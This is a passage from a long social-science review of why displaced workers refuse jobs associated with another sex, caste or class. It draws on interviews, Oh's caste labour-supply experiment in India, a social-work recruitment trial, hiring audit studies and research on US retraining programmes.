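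If disapproval of unemployment hurts, it should also make people accept jobs sooner. Stutzer and Lalive (2003), in *The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being*, found that unemployed people in Switzerland got jobs faster and were less happy where the norm that people should work was stronger. They measured the norm by local support for cutting unemployment benefits in a national referendum.

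Unemployed people found jobs faster in places that voted to cut benefits, but they were also less happy there. Together, these results make social pressure a more likely explanation than a better job market. Those places may have had more vacancies, so that fewer voters expected to need benefits. That would explain the faster job finding, but not so easily the unhappiness, since people with good prospects should worry less.

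In the acceptance rule, this pressure is d, which lowers the reservation wage for every job, including those coded for the other sex. A 55-year-old miner can escape this pressure more easily than a 35-year-old. This could help explain why older American miners lost more years of work than younger ones, though worse health and easier access to benefits would have the same effect.

### The jobs unemployed men say they would pass up

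The survey experiment in *Gendered skills and unemployed men's resistance to women's work* comes closest to the case of the man who won't apply to the care agency. Researchers asked 441 unemployed men whether they would pass up jobs that differed in pay, in the share of women doing them and in whether they required skills seen as masculine or feminine. The men were willing to work in jobs with many women, but they resisted jobs that required skills seen as feminine, even if that meant staying unemployed longer.

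This may explain how unemployment can push men into female-dominated jobs while they still avoid care work. Many of the men in Yavorsky and Dill's study took office jobs, where most colleagues may be women but the work doesn't involve washing or comforting strangers. We can therefore infer little from their moves about what men would do if the only jobs available were in home care. Men may also resist caring tasks because they think they would do them badly, rather than out of shame.

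The men thought that other unemployed men would be more likely than they were to pass up both kinds of job. Some may have been embarrassed to admit their own reluctance and attributed it to others. Or they may sincerely overestimate how much other men mind, in which case some are avoiding these jobs for fear of contempt they would rarely meet. However, Irmert's Polish respondents guessed other people's views of male nurses, and their guesses were close to the views people actually gave.

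Men's survey answers may also change under financial pressure. A man who says he would stay unemployed rather than do care work has not yet turned down a wage, and he might take the job after six months without one. The work histories record what men did when money was at stake, but they leave out the offers men refused.

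## Interviews with workers who lost their occupation

For an article published in 2009, the British sociologist Darren Nixon asked 35 unemployed men in Manchester which jobs they had turned down and why. Many men with few skills had stopped working there while service employment was growing. The interviewees ranged from 18-to-25-year-olds to men over 40, and most had no qualifications. Whatever their age, they disliked the idea of serving customers for a living.

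Nixon's earlier article, *'I just like working with my hands'* (2006), which also draws on 35 interviews, reports that the men kept looking for the kinds of manual job that were disappearing. This is close to what Katz called retrospective wait unemployment.

### Having to defer to customers

Their main objection was to emotional labour, the American sociologist Arlie Hochschild's 1983 term for managing one's feelings, and how one shows them, because the job requires it. The men associated it with servility, according to Nickson and Korczynski's *Aesthetic Labour, Emotional Labour and Masculinity* (2009), the editorial that introduced Nixon's article. In everyday life the younger men would "front up", or turn aggressive, when challenged. Shop work required them to stay docile, and "they simply couldn't do it", Nixon writes in a passage quoted in *Eat it and smile* (2010), a post on the blog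 Club Troppo. But in a factory or warehouse, men could relieve stress by shouting, swearing and play-fighting.

The men did want some service jobs, including hospital portering, driving and security work. Nixon attributes this to the control workers keep in these jobs, such as a bus driver's power to throw a rude passenger off. These jobs usually pay little, so low pay was probably not the men's main objection to shop work. Hospital porters also work alongside many women, which fits the survey experiment in which unemployed men accepted female colleagues but resisted skills seen as feminine.

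"Couldn't do it" can mean two things. A man may find deference humiliating, or he may know that he would lose his temper with rude customers and be sacked. In the second case he is right about his abilities, and the obstacle is a missing skill. Many of the younger men had already been through training schemes meant to improve their "soft skills" and "attitude". Their unemployment is only weak evidence that such training fails, because Nixon was interviewing unemployed men and would have missed anyone the training had helped into a shop job.

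It is unclear whether men like these would also refuse home care. A frail patient who needs help washing has little power over the aide, so Nixon's reasoning suggests that care could be less humiliating than working a till. Steven Lopez argued from case studies that some nursing homes give their staff a good deal of freedom in how they care for people. But unlike shop work, care involves washing strangers.

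### Pay and prospects

Pay mattered more in Scotland. Lindsay and McQuaid (2004), in *Avoiding the 'McJobs'*, surveyed 300 registered unemployed people about entry-level jobs in shops, hospitality and call centres. A substantial minority ruled out jobs in shops and hospitality under any circumstances. Older men, people who wanted relatively high wages and people who had never done service work were especially reluctant.

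Nickson and Korczynski add that many of the older men called these jobs women's work. But men over 25 were also looking for more than £200 a week, or £5 an hour for a 40-hour week, which excluded many of the jobs. Either reason would have been enough for a refusal, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have accepted the same job at £250. Younger men had surprisingly few prejudices of this kind, but they thought the jobs were dead ends.

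Call centres were less popular than shops or hospitality with almost every group. Dislike of women's work can't explain this, because it would have put off older men more than everyone else, as it may have done with shops. In interviews with 220 unemployed people in Glasgow, reported in Lindsay (2005), *Good jobs, McJobs and skills*, some job seekers also thought they lacked the soft skills the work required, while others were arguably overqualified.

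A job's prospects may matter as much as its wage. Many male students, mostly middle-class, work in shops and bars, which Nickson and Korczynski describe as largely a pragmatic way to earn money while studying. A student can regard the job as temporary, but a 45-year-old machinist who takes it may see it as what he will be from now on, and he also has a household to support on the same pay.

### Being seen, and staying loyal

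A man can also refuse a job because of what his neighbours would say. In their 2012 book *Gender, Work and Community After De-Industrialisation*, Valerie Walkerdine and Luis Jimenez examine how an industrial community copes with closure after two centuries of threats to its existence. In the chapter *What about the Women?*, they argue that women's unpaid work at home gave such communities much of their continuity. If so, a man who takes paid care work breaks with an arrangement the whole community depended on, and his family may mind as much as his friends do.

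Jimenez later studied young unemployed men in a South Wales town that had lost its steelworks. According to Nixon's *Yearning to Labour?* (2018), friends, family and the wider community "bullied and shamed" them for taking low-paid service jobs seen as unsuitable for men. This is the mockery in Akerlof and Kranton's model. Nixon stresses that the men took the jobs anyway because they wanted to earn their own living and provide for their families. Interviews with men who had turned down such jobs because of the pressure might have given a different impression.

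Loyalty to a community is easy to confuse with fear of its contempt, and none of these studies separates the two, partly because the people who would mock a man are often the people he is loyal to. A man who only fears contempt can escape it by moving, whereas one who is loyal to his town would rather stay, and might take a care job there if his neighbours accepted it.

Loyalties can also weaken between generations. *Steely determination?*, a study of fifteen former Sheffield steelworkers and their sons, found that the fathers policed their sons' behaviour to some extent, but the sons had more choices about work. Some sons kept their fathers' idea of masculinity, while others changed or rejected it.

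Hochschild later turned to eastern Kentucky, where coal jobs had been disappearing. In *Stolen Pride* (2024), based on several years of interviews around the small city of Pikeville, she describes people who hold themselves responsible for how their lives turn out, and so feel ashamed of losing work even when the whole industry is shrinking. She connects this shame to their politics. Shame at losing work should make a man more willing to take a care job, unless he would be more ashamed of doing that job than of being out of work.

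### Engineers who kept their trade

A strong occupational identity does not always keep people out of work. BT, Britain's national telephone company, cut over 100,000 jobs in the ten years after its privatisation in 1984. For *Older Workers and Occupational Identity in the Telecommunications Industry*, MacKenzie and Marks (2018) interviewed 26 late-career and retired engineers in 2013 and 2014, all men in their late fifties to early-to-mid seventies. Most had started as apprentices in the 1960s and left in the early 1990s. The redundancies were voluntary, so these men had more choice than a miner whose pit closed.

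The former BT engineers thought of themselves first as telephone engineers and second as BT employees. "That is me, that's the main core," one said. Most stayed in telecoms after leaving. Many worked for the same subcontractor, founded by another former BT engineer who recruited through the men's network of old colleagues. They also phoned each other for technical advice or an extra pair of hands. Some found it easier to be the engineer they wanted to be after leaving BT, because reorganisations there had reduced their hands-on work and freedom to make decisions.

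This was possible because their trade still existed outside BT. The government had opened the industry to competition, and new firms needed their skills. Large severance payments and, in some cases, early pensions also let them turn down jobs with long journeys or unsocial hours. The British miners' occupation, by contrast, had nearly vanished, so an equally strong attachment to it could only make another job harder to accept.

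The interviews probably overstate how well BT's engineers did. MacKenzie and Marks found the men through a union branch for retired members, which is more likely to include people who had stayed in touch with old colleagues than those who had not. The men were also describing events from some twenty years earlier, and MacKenzie and Marks acknowledge that old workmates can come to share one version of what happened.

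The engineers' network suggests that men may also stay in men's jobs because they find work through other men. In Discover Society's *'It's not like that anymore'* (2020), Mo, a young Englishman, hopes that a friend will get him into the warehouse where the friend works. Others in the study dismissed shop work as "jobs for girls", though they also said it was hard to find. If a man hears about vacancies mostly from male friends in warehouses, he may end up in a warehouse without refusing a shop job.

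### Office workers

Deference to customers is unlikely to be the main obstacle for office workers displaced by AI, since many of them already have to be polite to clients and managers. The doctoral dissertation *Identity as Chronic Strain and Coping Strategy in the Job Loss Process* describes a different difficulty, based on two interviews, about three months apart, with each of 25 unemployed or underemployed former white-collar employees. They were distressed when their circumstances no longer matched their idea of themselves, for example when the person they had been at work seemed to have no connection with their present life.

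The dissertation describes three paths after job loss: shifting to another identity, sustaining the old one, and an "identity void" in which a person has neither. Social status and involvement in institutions such as the family affected which paths were open to a person. For example, a laid-off accountant with children may be able to think of herself mainly as a mother for a while, an option not open to one who lives alone. Three months is too short to tell whether sustaining the old identity delays a return to work.

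For *Navigating Involuntary Career Changes* (2025), Caroline Brazier, Michaël Parmentier and Jonas Masdonati interviewed twelve people in French-speaking Switzerland who had to change career, then interviewed them again a year later. Six had to change because of their health. The other six, who had all done white-collar or professional work, had lost a job and had poor prospects in their field.

| Former job and age | Situation at the second interview | Identity, according to the researchers |
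|---|---|---|
| Flight coordinator, 41 | Part-time job in customer service | Stabilised |
| Librarian, 41 | Unemployed after a contract as an archivist | Stabilised |
| Geologist and instructor, 45 | Short temporary job as a geologist | Rebuilt |
| Executive assistant, 45 | Full-time human resources manager | Stabilised |
| Art teaching assistant, 47 | Part-time job remaking used clothes | Rebuilt |
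| Head of a logistics business, 58 | Unemployed | Stuck in the loss |

The flight coordinator had loved aviation since he was twelve and still found it hard to give up. He took the customer service job anyway, which he called "not actually a wow job".

The former head of a logistics business comes closest to being someone kept out of work by his identity. He was angry and discouraged at both interviews, and a year on he had lowered his hopes from being a leader to "holding on". But he had been applying for jobs and getting no replies. A year of that could by itself make someone give up a new idea of himself, so his distress may have been more an effect of unemployment than a cause.

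The three people stuck in their loss included a builder whose doctor had certified him unfit for work and a surgeon who could no longer operate for health reasons. The surgeon was already teaching part-time, while the librarian, who had come to terms with her loss, was unemployed. In this small group, recovering an identity and finding a job did not reliably go together.

An identity can also change quickly. A 29-year-old carpenter who had to leave the trade because of his health was retraining in geomatics (surveying and mapping) a year later. By then he rejected the macho camaraderie of building sites, which he had valued at the first interview. He was young and had public support while he retrained. Everyone in the study had sought career counselling, so the sample excludes people who had given up looking for help.

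### From reasons to behaviour

These interviews show that the motives exist and reveal distinctions that job records cannot. For example, the men Nixon interviewed were happy to drive a bus, so they did not dislike service jobs in general. But interviews like these cannot show how common a motive is, because the answers depend partly on how researchers find people to interview.

Suppose a factory lays off 100 men, 20 of whom would never take a service job. A year later, 5 of those 20 and 70 of the other 80 have found work. A researcher who interviews all 25 men still unemployed will find that 15 of them, or 60%, refuse service work, compared with 20% of all the men laid off.

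Interviews can also understate resistance to service work by including only men who took it. Steven Roberts interviewed young working-class men who already had jobs in shops and found that they accepted service work, including its emotional labour. When he followed men like these over seven years, he found that insecure employment had unsettled them more than the work itself. Nixon attributes the contrast with his own findings to schooling, since Roberts's men had better qualifications. That may be right, but the contrast could also come from sampling, because Roberts's sample excluded men who had refused shop work and Nixon's excluded men who had settled into it.

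People may also give interviewers the reasons that sound best. In *Poverty and Insecurity*, Shildrick and colleagues concluded from interviews that people love having a job and hate claiming benefits. The 13 welfare-to-work staff they interviewed gave a less favourable account, which the researchers put down to bias. The writer of an LSE blog post, who heard similar comments from 40 such staff, objects that both groups have strengths and weaknesses as witnesses. Staff see how people actually search for work, but mostly meet those who have not found any.

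People may take work they sincerely object to. Cross and Bagilhole interviewed ten men in jobs mostly done by women, such as cleaning and nursing, and found that redundancy had often pushed the working-class men into them. Some of these men protected their sense of masculinity by stressing their pride in doing a proper job. Ben Lupton interviewed 27 men and found that many of the working-class men had firm ideas about what work suited a man but were doing women's jobs anyway.

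The best evidence that attitudes affect behaviour comes from surveys that follow people for decades. Dunn (2021), in *Attitudes to work and time spent unemployed across 30 years*, used data on British people born in 1958 and 1970 who had been asked whether they would prefer an unattractive job or no job. Their answers predicted how long they were unemployed between the ages of 16 and 46 about as well as established risk factors did. Some may have come to prefer joblessness because they could get only bad jobs. The questions were also about unattractive jobs in general, so the answers cannot show how many people rejected a job because it was seen as women's work.

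## Experiments with job offers and job applications

People who answer survey or interview questions about a job have rarely been offered it. An experimenter can offer people a job and change only which group they associate with the work. The clearest such experiment took place in rural India and concerned caste rather than sex.

### Tasks that belong to other castes

Castes are hereditary groups ranked by status, and some have had their own occupations for centuries. In *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, Oh (2021) offered simple tasks associated with those occupations to casual labourers in the state of Odisha, men who do unskilled work by the day.

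Oh first established which tasks people associated with particular castes. Of 151 local men, 97 percent linked mending leather shoes to the Mochi caste, 84 percent linked sweeping latrines to the Hadi and 72 percent linked washing clothes to the Dhoba. She paired each task with a similar one that nobody linked to the same caste: mending grass mats, sweeping animal sheds and washing farming tools. Another 209 men ranked cards naming seven castes by status.

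Recruiters went to 141 villages in the slack farming season, when labourers were finding about two days of paid work a week, and advertised a one-day job making paper bags. Of the men who were interested, 630 took part in the experiment.

1. A surveyor described 32 versions of the job. Each lasted five hours and paid 300 rupees, and most of the time went on paper bags. The remaining 10 to 90 minutes went on one of eight extra tasks, which the man would do in a private space.
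2. The man accepted or refused each version.
3. Dice and scratch cards picked one version. If he had accepted it, he could do the job and collect the pay. If he had refused it, he got no job.

Since any answer might cost him a day's pay or commit him to a task, he had good reason to answer honestly.

The ten-minute versions matter most, because even a dull or tiring task isn't much of a hardship for ten minutes. A man who gives up a day's pay to avoid ten minutes of washing clothes objects to doing it at all. Acceptance fell as the extra task got longer, but the drop was small compared with the differences in acceptance between tasks.

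Mending shoes may still be more unpleasant than mending mats, whatever the worker's caste. Oh allowed for this by looking at men from the caste linked to each task, who accepted the caste-linked job and its paired version equally often, about 72 percent of the time. Men from other castes were 23 percentage points less likely to accept the caste-linked task than the paired task if it belonged to a caste ranked above their own, and 51 points less likely if it belonged to a caste ranked below. 85 percent of the men turned down at least one job that involved another caste's task.

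The extra reluctance about lower-ranked castes is the more robust result. Oh repeated the analysis seven times, leaving out one caste each time, and the additional gap stayed between 23 and 35 points. The gap for higher-ranked castes ranged from 6 points, which could be chance, when she left out the Mochi, to 41 when she left out the Hadi. That gap may also partly reflect practice, because men are more likely to have done their own caste's tasks for pay.

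If anything, the men's answers understate their reluctance. Only 67 percent of those who drew a version of the job they had accepted went on to do it. Workers in the region often miss casual jobs, but these men were more likely to drop out if the extra task was associated with another caste.

(These figures come from the working paper of December 2021. The published article, Oh (2023), reaches the same conclusions. In Oh's *This job is not for me*, an earlier summary, the total gap for lower-ranked castes is 47 points instead of 51.)

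### Refusing in private

A man might refuse work associated with another caste because he would feel diminished or because his neighbours would hear of it. To separate these reasons, Oh had surveyors tell men in randomly chosen villages that a village meeting would discuss all their choices. In the other villages, the surveyors promised to keep the choices private, except for whether a man would wash farming tools, a task with no link to caste.

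Publicity widened the 23-point gap by 2 points and narrowed the additional gap for lower-ranked castes by 3. Both changes could easily be due to chance, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a true difference of ten points.

Concern for his reputation in the village can't explain why a man refuses a task when nobody will find out. The reasons the men gave afterwards also suggest that identity mattered more than reputation. Half the answers about caste-linked tasks concerned identity alone, such as feeling ashamed or thinking the task was for lower castes. A quarter mentioned both identity and other people's reactions, and only 7 percent mentioned other people's reactions alone.

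The men may not have believed the promise of privacy, and they still had to tell the surveyor. But when another research team made a similar promise to labourers in Odisha, the labourers became more willing to work for less than the going wage. So labourers there seem to take such promises seriously when their reputation is at stake.

Contempt may still matter. Publicity can affect only the men who would accept a job in private, because the others will refuse either way, and in Odisha few of those who would accept seem to have feared the village's opinion. The men's private feelings may also have come from the village. In Oh's survey, people disapproved of breaking caste rules about as often as they thought their friends and neighbours would, so telling them that their neighbours don't mind would be false and wouldn't help.

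### Ten times the daily wage

Oh tested whether higher pay would overcome the men's reluctance, using 106 new labourers from two castes that had no link to any of the tasks. They had already started a day of making paper bags for 300 rupees when a surveyor offered them a bonus to switch to another task for 10, 30 or 60 minutes. The bonus went up to 3,000 rupees, nearly a month's earnings at that time of year, and a draw again made one of each man's answers binding.

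Even for the largest bonus, 43 percent of workers refused to spend ten minutes on a task linked to another caste, compared with 15 percent for the paired tasks. The American Economic Association's *Social identity and labor market decisions* (2023), a summary of the published article, describes the 43 percent as "almost half."

The 28-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of caste than the 43 percent. Someone who turns down a month's pay for ten minutes of sweeping an animal shed may think all such work is beneath him or may suspect a trick, and both reasons would also apply to caste-linked tasks.

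Most men would either switch for a bonus of 30 rupees or less, a tenth of the day's wage, or refuse whatever the bonus. Only about a fifth would switch for some larger bonus. This pattern resembles the invented town where a subsidy changed nobody's decision, and it fits Bénabou and Tirole's idea of a taboo that no wage can overcome. Both groups included men from the same castes, so a man's caste was not enough to predict which group he was in.

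### How far caste resembles sex and class

Caste probably imposes a stronger code than most that displaced American or British workers face. Religious ideas about purity support it, and some people still practise untouchability, the illegal custom of shunning the lowest castes. Oh also chose tasks with especially strong caste associations. Codes about men's and women's work are looser and can fade, as the one about serving food has. Class codes are looser still, since no rule forbids a machinist to take a retail job, though he may feel he has lost status.

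The size of the effect in Odisha is therefore a poor guide to its size in Ohio or Durham. But the experiment is evidence that identity alone can lead people to refuse work, even when pay, effort, colleagues and employer are held constant and nobody is watching. Critics of the identity explanation can no longer argue that such refusals must be about money or skill.

Oh's result on rank may also apply to gender. If people most strongly resist work linked to lower-status groups, and women's jobs have lower status than men's, we would expect men to mind taking jobs associated with the other gender more than women do, which is what Suh found. Oh could not test this because all her participants were men.

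In some ways a real job should provoke more reluctance than the experiment did, because an aide washes people all week and her neighbours know what she does for a living. In other ways it should provoke less, because a machinist who refuses every care job may lose years of pay, while a labourer who refused in the main experiment lost one day's. The machinist also has time to get used to the idea.

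The men who refused some jobs were still willing to do other work, since all of them had come forward to make paper bags. Oh cites an estimate that 17 percent of Indian men work in their caste's traditional occupation, compared with the 9 percent expected if people were spread across occupations at random. Caste therefore affects which jobs men do, but most men work outside their caste's traditional occupation.

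### Recruiting men into social work

A second experiment studied women's work in a rich country, although it tried to make the job more attractive instead of measuring how much men disliked it. Delfino (2024), in *Breaking Gender Barriers*, worked with an organisation that recruits social workers across Britain. More than 70 percent of social workers are women. The organisation offers a two-year training post to graduates and final-year students in almost any subject, at a salary close to the starting pay of nurses and primary school teachers.

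In the autumn of 2017, people who had registered their interest on its website received an email inviting them to apply. Delfino randomly varied two things in that email. One was a photograph of a current social worker, either a man or a woman. The other was the reported share of a past cohort that had received "commendable or excellent" feedback on their work with families, either 66 or 89 percent. Both figures were true, but they came from different cohorts. A separate group received the ordinary email, without a photograph or a statistic. The candidates didn't know they were in an experiment, and the recruiters didn't know which email each candidate had received.

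The man's photograph did not raise men's applications, but men were 14 percent more likely to apply if they read that 66 percent had done well than if they read that 89 percent had.

Delfino explains this by the return on talent. A job in which more people succeed sounds safer, but if nearly everyone gets top marks, being good at it makes little difference. If a third of people fall short, an able person can stand out. In a separate survey, people who rated their own ability highly expected to rank higher among the applicants after reading the 66 percent figure, and people who rated it low expected to rank lower. In another survey, both sexes expected men to be worse social workers than women, and men were more pessimistic. At the organisation, men and women performed about equally well.

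The case for the 66 percent message is weaker when it is compared with the ordinary email. Of the men who received the ordinary email, 53 percent applied, 11 percent got an offer and 9 percent accepted one. The table, based on the online appendix to Delfino's article, shows how the men who received each of the other four emails differed from these men, in percentage points.

| Photograph and statistic | Applied | Got an offer | Accepted an offer |
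|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 89 percent | −1 | −7 | −6 |
| Woman, 66 percent | +7 | −2 | −5 |
| Man, 89 percent | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| Man, 66 percent | +5 | +1 | −1 |

None of the four emails brought in more men than the ordinary one. The differences in applications could all be due to chance, and the only clear effects are the falls in offers and acceptances after the email with a woman's photograph and the 89 percent figure. The safest conclusion is therefore that the 89 percent message does harm compared with the 66 percent one. An employer who sends neither message has less to gain than the 14 percent suggests.

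Delfino also found that men recruited with the 66 percent message performed a quarter of a standard deviation better on the job than those recruited with the 89 percent message. But only about 40 men who received one of the four emails took the job, so this result is fragile.

### Which identity claim the photograph tests

The photograph tests one version of the identity explanation, that men avoid a job because they see few men doing it and would apply if they saw more. Delfino's results weaken this version, because her estimate for men rules out an increase in applications of more than about five percentage points.

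One photograph may be too weak a treatment. In a survey, people who saw the man's picture guessed that 68 percent of applicants were women, compared with 74 percent among those who saw the woman's, so the picture did little to change their idea of the job. But women who saw the man's photograph were about 5 percentage points less likely to apply than those who saw the woman's. In Delfino's surveys, the man's picture made women see the job as less suitable for women and suspect that the employer preferred men. However, the estimate for men is too imprecise to show that they reacted differently from women.

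Delfino ran a further experiment at 52 universities. Nearly 2,900 people who had signed up at recruitment events received a follow-up email with photographs of men, photographs of women or no photographs. Men were twice as likely to visit the organisation's website if their email showed men, but no more likely to apply.

The result does not count against other versions of the identity explanation. A photograph of a man does not change the work itself, so it should not attract men who resist skills they see as feminine, like the unemployed men in the survey experiment. It would also have little effect if the association between social work and women is too strong for a picture to change, which is how Delfino interprets the result.

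She also observed men late in the process, since everyone in her main comparison had already registered. Only 19 percent of them were men. Among those sent the ordinary email, 53 percent of men and 59 percent of women applied, so most of the shortage of men had arisen before anyone opened the email. Men who considered social work unsuitable for men had probably never visited the website.

The statistic supports a different explanation, that some men stay away because they expect to do badly, or to get no credit for doing well. Employers can change these expectations more easily than a man's idea of himself. Delfino estimates that the 66 percent message raised applications as much as an 11 percent pay rise would have. But the two explanations overlap. A man may expect to be bad at caring because he grew up hearing that men are, and wanting to stand out at work may be part of how he sees himself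 as a man.

These candidates had graduated or were about to, and were choosing among careers. The men were 29 on average. A laid-off machinist of 50 has different worries about care work and is not offered a graduate salary to do it.

### Employers who prefer the other sex

In both experiments, the employers wanted to hire the workers. Delfino's partner was trying to recruit more men and trained its recruiters to avoid bias. Among applicants who had received the ordinary email, 21 percent of men and 15 percent of women got an offer. A man who applies to an ordinary nursery or care agency may be treated differently.

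Audit studies can measure hiring discrimination by sending employers matched applications. *Gender discrimination in hiring* used more than 3,200 invented applications for jobs in 15 occupations in Sweden. Men were about half as likely as women to get a positive reply in female-dominated occupations, but the two did about equally well in male-dominated and mixed ones.

In a study published in 2022, Gunn Elisabeth Birkelund and colleagues ran the same hiring experiment in six countries. Overall, employers favoured women over men in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, and showed no clear preference in Norway or the United States. They favoured women for jobs held mostly by women but did not favour men for jobs held mostly by men.

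For *Uneven Patterns of Inequality* (2019), Jill Yavorsky sent applications for working-class and middle-class jobs in the United States. Men were at a disadvantage in female-dominated jobs of both kinds. Women were at a disadvantage in male-dominated working-class jobs, such as factory work, but not in male-dominated middle-class ones. Averaging across all male-dominated jobs can hide this difference, which matters most for women without degrees who might want to become mechanics or electricians.

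*Gender Composition Predicts Gender Bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) reanalysed audit experiments from around the world, going back to the 1980s. Some had found discrimination against women and others against men, and much of the disagreement came from differences in the occupations studied. On average, employers favoured men in occupations where most workers were men, which tended to pay better, and women in occupations where most were women.

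Such preferences can matter a great deal to someone who keeps applying. Suppose women have a 10 percent chance of a positive reply to each application for a care job and men have a 5 percent chance, in line with the Swedish ratio. After 20 applications each, 12 percent of the women would have received no positive reply, compared with 36 percent of the men.

The real disadvantage of a displaced man could be larger or smaller than the audits suggest. The invented applicants are usually young and have relevant experience, whereas a former miner has neither advantage. But care agencies that can't fill their rotas may not be choosy. Audits also record only the employer's first reply, so they don't show whether interviews would reduce or increase the disadvantage.

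### Employers who avoid the unemployed

Employers may also be put off by how long an applicant has been out of work. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo tested this in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013) by sending about 12,000 invented CVs, with varying lengths of unemployment, to some 3,000 adverts for sales, customer service and office jobs in 100 American cities. The share of applicants who got a callback fell from about 7 percent after one month of unemployment to about 4 percent after eight months, then levelled off.

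The fall was steeper in cities with low unemployment. This suggests that employers treat a long gap as a sign that other employers have turned the person down, which is a stronger sign when jobs are plentiful. If so, a gap should do less damage in a town where the mine has just closed, because employers there know why the applicants are out of work. It might do more damage if the same people moved to a thriving city.

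Later audits disagree about how general the effect is. In Sweden, Eriksson and Rooth found in 2014 that employers ignored past spells of unemployment, but that applicants for low- and medium-skilled jobs got fewer replies if they had been out of work for at least the previous nine months. Two American studies found no penalty, one by Farber, Silverman and von Wachter on experienced, college-educated women applying for administrative jobs, and one by Nunley and colleagues on recent graduates. The applicants differ so much between studies that the results may all be correct. Employers may learn less from a gap in the CV of a graduate or an experienced secretary than from a gap in a CV with little else on it.

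Farber and colleagues found that employers were less likely to call back women aged 50 or over, as well as applicants who had taken a low-level interim job after losing their old one. Nunley and colleagues similarly found that graduates working in jobs below their qualifications got fewer interview requests. If working on a till would make employers less likely to call back a displaced executive assistant than spending the same months out of work, it is sensible for her to refuse the job. Her refusal would not be evidence that she looks down on shop work, though an interviewer might well interpret it as pride.

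Getting fewer callbacks may not make people much less likely to find work. Jarosch and Pilossoph built a model of hiring in which employers avoid interviewing the long-term unemployed because they expect the interviews to fail. When they fitted it to the callback results, most of the lost interviews would not have led to a job anyway, so losing them slowed people's return to work only modestly. That result depends on employers being right about which applicants to leave out, which an audit can't check because its applicants are fictitious.

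### When rejection looks like reluctance

Suppose two former machinists have both been out of work for a year. One has never applied for a care job because he thinks it is women's work. The other applied for 20, heard nothing and gave up. Their employment records would look the same, and a researcher using such records to compare men with women would see only that men do not move into care.

Asking the men may not settle it either. The second man may say he never really wanted the job, because that is easier than saying nobody wanted him. Bénabou and Tirole's account of how people protect beliefs about themselves allows for this, since he can keep a higher opinion of himself if he remembers a choice instead of a rejection. His reluctance would be real by the time an interviewer asked, but employers would have caused it.

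In *The Stigma Trap* (2024), the American sociologist Ofer Sharone describes a related process among people with far better prospects. He interviewed college-educated, experienced workers who had been unemployed for a long time, as well as recruiters and career coaches. One of the workers had a doctorate in mathematics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three decades of experience in the technology industry. Sharone argues that a long spell of unemployment can lead recruiters to disregard such a record. The stigma also affects friendships and marriages, and people start to see themselves as the recruiters seem to see them.

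Someone in that position may stop applying because each application could bring further confirmation that he is worth less than he thought. This is also an identity cost, but it comes from looking for work rather than from any particular occupation, so it would deter him from applying for a job as an engineer as much as for one as an aide. Interviews can show that this happens but not how often. The audits that found no penalty for long unemployment among educated applicants suggest that it may be less common than the book implies.

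Rejection and reluctance can also reinforce each other. A man who holds out for his old job for eight months, whether from pride or because he expects the plant to reopen, may find that other employers have lost interest by the time he is willing to take other work, and he may then stay unemployed for years. Attributing the whole spell to reluctance would overstate the role of identity, but studying only his later applications would miss it.

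Application records could distinguish a machinist whom employers turned away from one who never applied. Delfino could see who applied and who received an offer, so she could tell that men in her sample were not losing out at the hiring stage. No comparable data exist for the miners and factory workers in the tax and earnings records, so it is unknown how much of their non-employment comes from employers turning them away and how much from never having applied.

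## Trials of retraining, job-search advice and wage insurance

Programmes for displaced workers offer another test of the identity explanation, because each removes an obstacle related to skill, information or pay. In the acceptance rule, w ≥ b + c, they raise w or add offers to choose from, but leave the identity cost c unchanged. If large identity costs kept most displaced workers out of work, the programmes should barely change their employment rate.

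Success in these trials is easier to interpret than failure, though. If a programme gets people back to work, lack of skill, information or pay was holding back at least those people, although others may still have refused because of identity. If a programme fails, identity is only one possible reason, since a bad course would also fail.

### Retraining after import competition

Trade Adjustment Assistance pays for courses for American workers who lose their jobs to imports or offshoring, and extends their unemployment benefits while they study. Workers who enrol differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, instead used differences between the investigators who decide the cases. The Department of Labor assigns each plant's application to an investigator, mainly according to who has time, and some investigators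 approve far more cases than others. Two similar groups of workers from the same industry can therefore get different decisions by luck. Being assigned an investigator who approved 10 percentage points more cases raised a group's chance of approval by about 6 points.

Hyman followed about 177,000 displaced workers who had held steady jobs and earned under $50,000 a year. The table shows how much more or less approved workers earned than comparable workers the department turned down.

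| Years after the decision | Difference in annual earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$8,100 |
| 1 | −$2,700 |
| 3 | +$9,300 |
| 5 | +$7,200 |
| 7 | +$7,900 |
| 9 | +$5,000 |
| 10 | +$1,000 |

Over the whole period, the approved workers earned about $50,000 more, even after subtracting the income they gave up while training. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from working about eight more weeks a year, and the rest from higher wages. By the tenth year the annual advantage had disappeared. Hyman thinks the short vocational courses taught skills that went out of date, and he reports that the gains lasted better in states with longer training. But the ninth-year gains were $5,800 in those states and $4,300 in the others, a small difference that gives his explanation only weak support.

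The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. An earlier evaluation by Mathematica Policy Research found that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers took up the programme. The gains in the table average about $6,500 a year from the second year to the tenth. If take-up was similar here, each participant must have gained between $14,000 and $26,000 a year, compared with average earnings of about $27,000 before the layoff. Either take-up was much higher in Hyman's sample or the estimate is too large, which is possible given its wide margins of error. The Mathematica evaluation matched participants with similar people on ordinary unemployment benefits and found little effect, although its trainees were looking for work during the Great Recession.

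In counties with high unemployment, approved workers were also about 28 percentage points more likely to have changed industry and 20 points more likely to be working in another commuting zone. Attachment to the old industry was probably not the main obstacle, since a funded course led so many people to leave it.

It is less clear whether the programme's trainees moved into jobs usually done by the other sex. Between 2001 and 2007, they most often aimed to become computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants or nursing aides, and several of these occupations employ mostly women. Many aircraft workers trained as refrigeration mechanics or tractor operators, but medical assisting was also popular among them. Aircraft plants employ mostly men, so some men probably did make such a move. However, Hyman does not report effects separately by sex or destination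 occupation, and women made up 53 percent of his sample.

People may also enrol without wanting the new job, because the programme extends benefits only for those in training. The typical participant received about $15,000 a year in benefits, compared with $7,500 for the course. A machinist might take a medical assistant's course to keep receiving benefits while he waits for the plant to reopen.

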